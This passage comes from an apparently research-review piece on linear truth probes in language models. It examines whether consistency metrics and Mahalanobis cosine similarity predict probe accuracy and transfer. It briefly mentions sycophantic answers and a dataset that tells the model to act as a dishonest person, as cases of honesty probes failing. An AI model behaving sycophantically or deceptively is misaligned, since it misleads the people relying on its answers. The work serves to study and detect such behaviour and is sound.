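Each of their pairs has a safe statement and a harmful one. One dataset has 625 pairs that differ by the word "not". Another has 622 pairs and also includes contrasting statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". They added "Yes" or "No" to each statement, which gives four scores per pair. The scores with "Yes" and "No" are s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement, and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one.

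Agreeing with the safe statement should be much the same as disagreeing with the harmful one, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ close to h⁺. Their first metric, Polar Consistency, measures the gaps:

PC = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

Each sign is +1 or −1, depending on whether the scores favour the safe or the harmful statement. PC is negative if the "Yes" scores favour one statement and the "No" scores favour the other. The ideal value of PC is zero.

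The second metric is the Contradiction Index:

CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

The first term is large when "Yes" scores highly for both statements, and the second is large when "No" scores highly for both. CI runs from 0 to 2, and lower values are supposed to be better.

Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate the metrics with invented scores:

| Case | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference for the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
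| Clear preference for the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Uninformative | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The uninformative case has the best (lowest) CI in the table. CI multiplies scores together, so low scores make it low whether or not they make sense. A probe that gave 0 to all four inputs would get 0, the best possible result, on both metrics.

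The ordinary negation check does better here. The scores for "Yes" and "No" after the same statement should add up to 1, and they do in the first two cases. In the uninformative case they add up to 0.63 for the safe statement and 0.28 for the harmful one.

CI also rises when a probe is uncertain, even if its scores are coherent. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything has a CI of 0.5 and a PC of zero. In the models with at least 2 billion parameters, the layers where probes separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy had a median CI of 0.410 and a median PC of 0.055. The constant probe is only slightly worse than a typical accurate layer on CI, and it is better on PC.

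These medians describe accurate layers, but a warning system has to predict accuracy from consistency. Only 28% of the layers in the larger models reached 75% accuracy. About half of those, or 14% of all layers, have a CI below their median of 0.410. If a quarter of the remaining layers were also below 0.410, they would make up 18% of all layers, so most layers with a CI this good would be below 75% accuracy. Sadiekh and colleagues plot the two metrics with accuracy shown by colour, but they don't calculate how well the metrics predict accuracy.

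The control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless token "ttt". In the larger models, this changed PC by an average of 0.274 and CI by 0.322, while switching between the two ordinary datasets changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The metrics therefore respond to the meaning of "not", rather than just to an extra token.

That result is useful, but it doesn't show that the metrics predict accuracy loss. Once "ttt" replaces "not", the two statements no longer have opposite meanings, so even a perfect probe could give them similar scores. Sadiekh and colleagues also limited this comparison to cases with at least 62.5% accuracy, which excludes many of the failures a warning should detect.

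Instruction-tuned models offer better evidence of a link. Their probes tended to have higher accuracy and lower PC and CI than those of the base models. But instruction tuning might have improved accuracy and consistency for separate reasons, and the comparison covers only a few model families.

The labels are another limitation, because harmful statements can be true and safe ones can be false. A probe could separate many of the pairs by detecting hostile language. Detecting the word "not" would be only about 53% accurate on the negation dataset, where it appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones.

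The experiment also trained and tested probes on the same kinds of statement. It compared layers, models and ways of writing a pair, but it didn't test a frozen probe on both a dataset where it works and one where it fails.

### Distance from coherence in three domains

In the "Given x, P" experiment by Dies and colleagues, the typical distance from coherence was roughly four times as large for medicines and word definitions as for cities. They describe the city facts as comparatively clear-cut, the medical facts as specialised and the definitions as more ambiguous, so one might expect accuracy to fall in that order.

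They give no accuracy figures for these probes, but in 2025 Dies, Maynard and colleagues found that probes of the same kind accepted only about 70% of the true word definitions. That fits the idea that coherence is worst where probes are least accurate, although the 2025 study used a partly different set of models. Even if accuracy and coherence ranked the three domains identically, it would be weak evidence. Three domains can be ordered in only six ways, so two unrelated measures would agree one time in six.

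The ranking also depends on how one measures violations. For cities, eight of the 12 models had no pairs that obeyed all four coherence rules. The same was true of five models for medicines and none for word definitions. The highest rate of exactly coherent pairs was 0.206%, for Gemma 7B on word definitions. Counting exactly coherent pairs therefore makes cities look like the least coherent domain, although their distance from coherence is the smallest.

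This is probably because the probes were more confident about cities, so even small errors could break the rules. For Llama 3.1 70B, the combined sentence had too high a probability of "neither" in 88.5% of the city pairs and 86.4% of the medical pairs. But the average excess in those pairs was only 0.047 for cities, compared with 0.179 for the medical pairs.

This matters for the direct test because a more accurate probe may also be more confident, and so break strict rules more often. Researchers who count violations should allow a small tolerance or also report the size of the errors. V doesn't have this problem because it counts only contradictory verdicts.

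Comparing models within a domain would be more informative than comparing the three domains. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had an average excess of 0.207 for "neither" on the city pairs that broke the rule, more than four times that of Llama 3.1 70B. If accuracy varied in the same way, that would suggest coherence is related to a probe's quality even when the subject stays the same. Dies and colleagues released their code and data, so someone could calculate the 36 accuracies and check.

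The kind of probe complicates such comparisons. Dies and colleagues point out that a mass-mean probe, which has the larger distances, can be informative about truth even if it distributes probability badly among "true", "false" and "neither". A large distance may therefore result from badly scaled scores, a fault that leaves AUROC unchanged.

### Predicting other kinds of failure

Dies and colleagues used relations between statements to predict how easily a model's answer changes under pressure, not how much accuracy a probe loses on new datasets. Their measure, graded stability, is calculated for each statement P that the probe accepts. It is the share of other statements x, among those the probe doesn't reject, for which "Given x, P" scores at least as high for "true" as the lowest-scoring statement the probe accepts.

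They then asked each model whether P was true and challenged its answer three times with messages such as "Are you sure about that?" After each challenge, they measured how much the probability of the original answer had changed. To rule out confidence as the explanation, they compared pairs of statements with nearly equal probe scores but different stability. A test of whether violations predict accuracy loss needs a similar control.

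The less stable statement moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain. The effects were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations, was entirely positive in 11, and was entirely negative in one. So relations between statements seem to carry some information that confidence alone does not, but the evidence is modest.

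Resistance to pressure doesn't establish accuracy either, since, as Dies and colleagues note, a wrong judgment that never changes would be highly stable. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) finds that answers a model gave with perfect self-consistency could still collapse after mild interference from the context, while answers that were coherent across a group of related facts were more resistant.

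*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) found that models' odds of error on financial questions were about 8.2 times as high when their answers were inconsistent. Yet 60% of all wrong answers were highly consistent, because about 90% of all answers were highly consistent and even a low error rate among them produced most of the mistakes. The share of errors that were highly consistent ranged from 48% to 83% across the four datasets, so a consistency filter tested on one dataset could miss many more errors on another.

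### Similarity between probe directions

Ying and colleagues found a much stronger predictor of transfer, but computing it requires labels. They compared the direction of a probe fitted to one dataset, θ_A, with that of a probe fitted to the new dataset, θ_B. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs of probes had a cosine near zero, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly.

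The ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has 8,192 dimensions at each layer, but most of the variation in the activations lies in fewer than 200. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations on the new dataset:

M = θ_A·Σθ_B / √[(θ_A·Σθ_A)(θ_B·Σθ_B)]

They call this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For example, θ_A = (1, 3) and θ_B = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, and the dimensions are uncorrelated, then M = (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes differ only in the second dimension, where the activations hardly vary, so they rank most statements similarly.

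Across pairs of datasets, M explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Azizian and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.59 between the ordinary cosine and AUROC, which means the cosine explained about 35% of the variation. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, R² was at least 0.957 for M and at most 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

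Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work, but what M measures probably explains much of the near-perfect fit. θ_A·Σθ_B is the covariance between θ_A·x and θ_B·x, so M is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the new dataset, before σ turns them into scores. Ying and colleagues' probes ranked statements of their own kind almost perfectly, so the new probe's outputs are a close substitute for the correct labels. M therefore comes close to measuring how well the old probe's outputs match the labels, which is much the same as what AUROC measures.

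Fitting θ_B requires labels, although calculating Σ does not. Anyone with those labels could measure the old probe's accuracy directly, and about 100 labels chosen at random would be enough to estimate it to within roughly 10 percentage points. M helps explain why a probe transfers, but it can't replace a consistency check when there are no labels. The R² of 0.98 is also not a fair target for V, because M uses information that V doesn't.

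Fitting the second probe with CCS would remove the need for labels. M would then show whether the old probe and the CCS probe agree. But CCS might find a feature other than truth. It also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so M could have the wrong sign.

### Existing data for the direct test

Researchers could run a first version of the direct test without new labels or sentences, by calculating V for transfers that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad have already measured. They wrote facts about cities, medicines and words in both affirmative and negated forms, and measured how several kinds of probe transfer between the three datasets on 16 models. The main weakness is that the test would cover only three datasets, however many models and probes it included.

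Ying and colleagues' data cover more kinds of failure. Their probe fitted to definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while the probes fitted to ordinary statements did little better than guessing on sycophantic answers. One of their datasets reverses what counts as honest by telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A probe fitted to that dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so its scores were partly inverted.

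Only some of their pairs would work for a negation check. "Peter Pan can fly" and "Peter Pan cannot fly" are opposites, but many other false statements change a number or a name instead. "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes" and "Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes" could both be false, so a researcher would have to write proper negations for them. Sycophantic answers are harder to negate because they choose a lettered option in a multiple-choice question. "The best answer is not (D)" is a valid negation, but a probe might respond to how unusual it is as a reply rather than to whether it is true.

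The partly inverted probe should be analysed separately, since its V could be low despite its poor AUROC. If so, including it with the others could hide a real link between violations and ordinary collapses, while leaving it out would make V look more reliable than it is.
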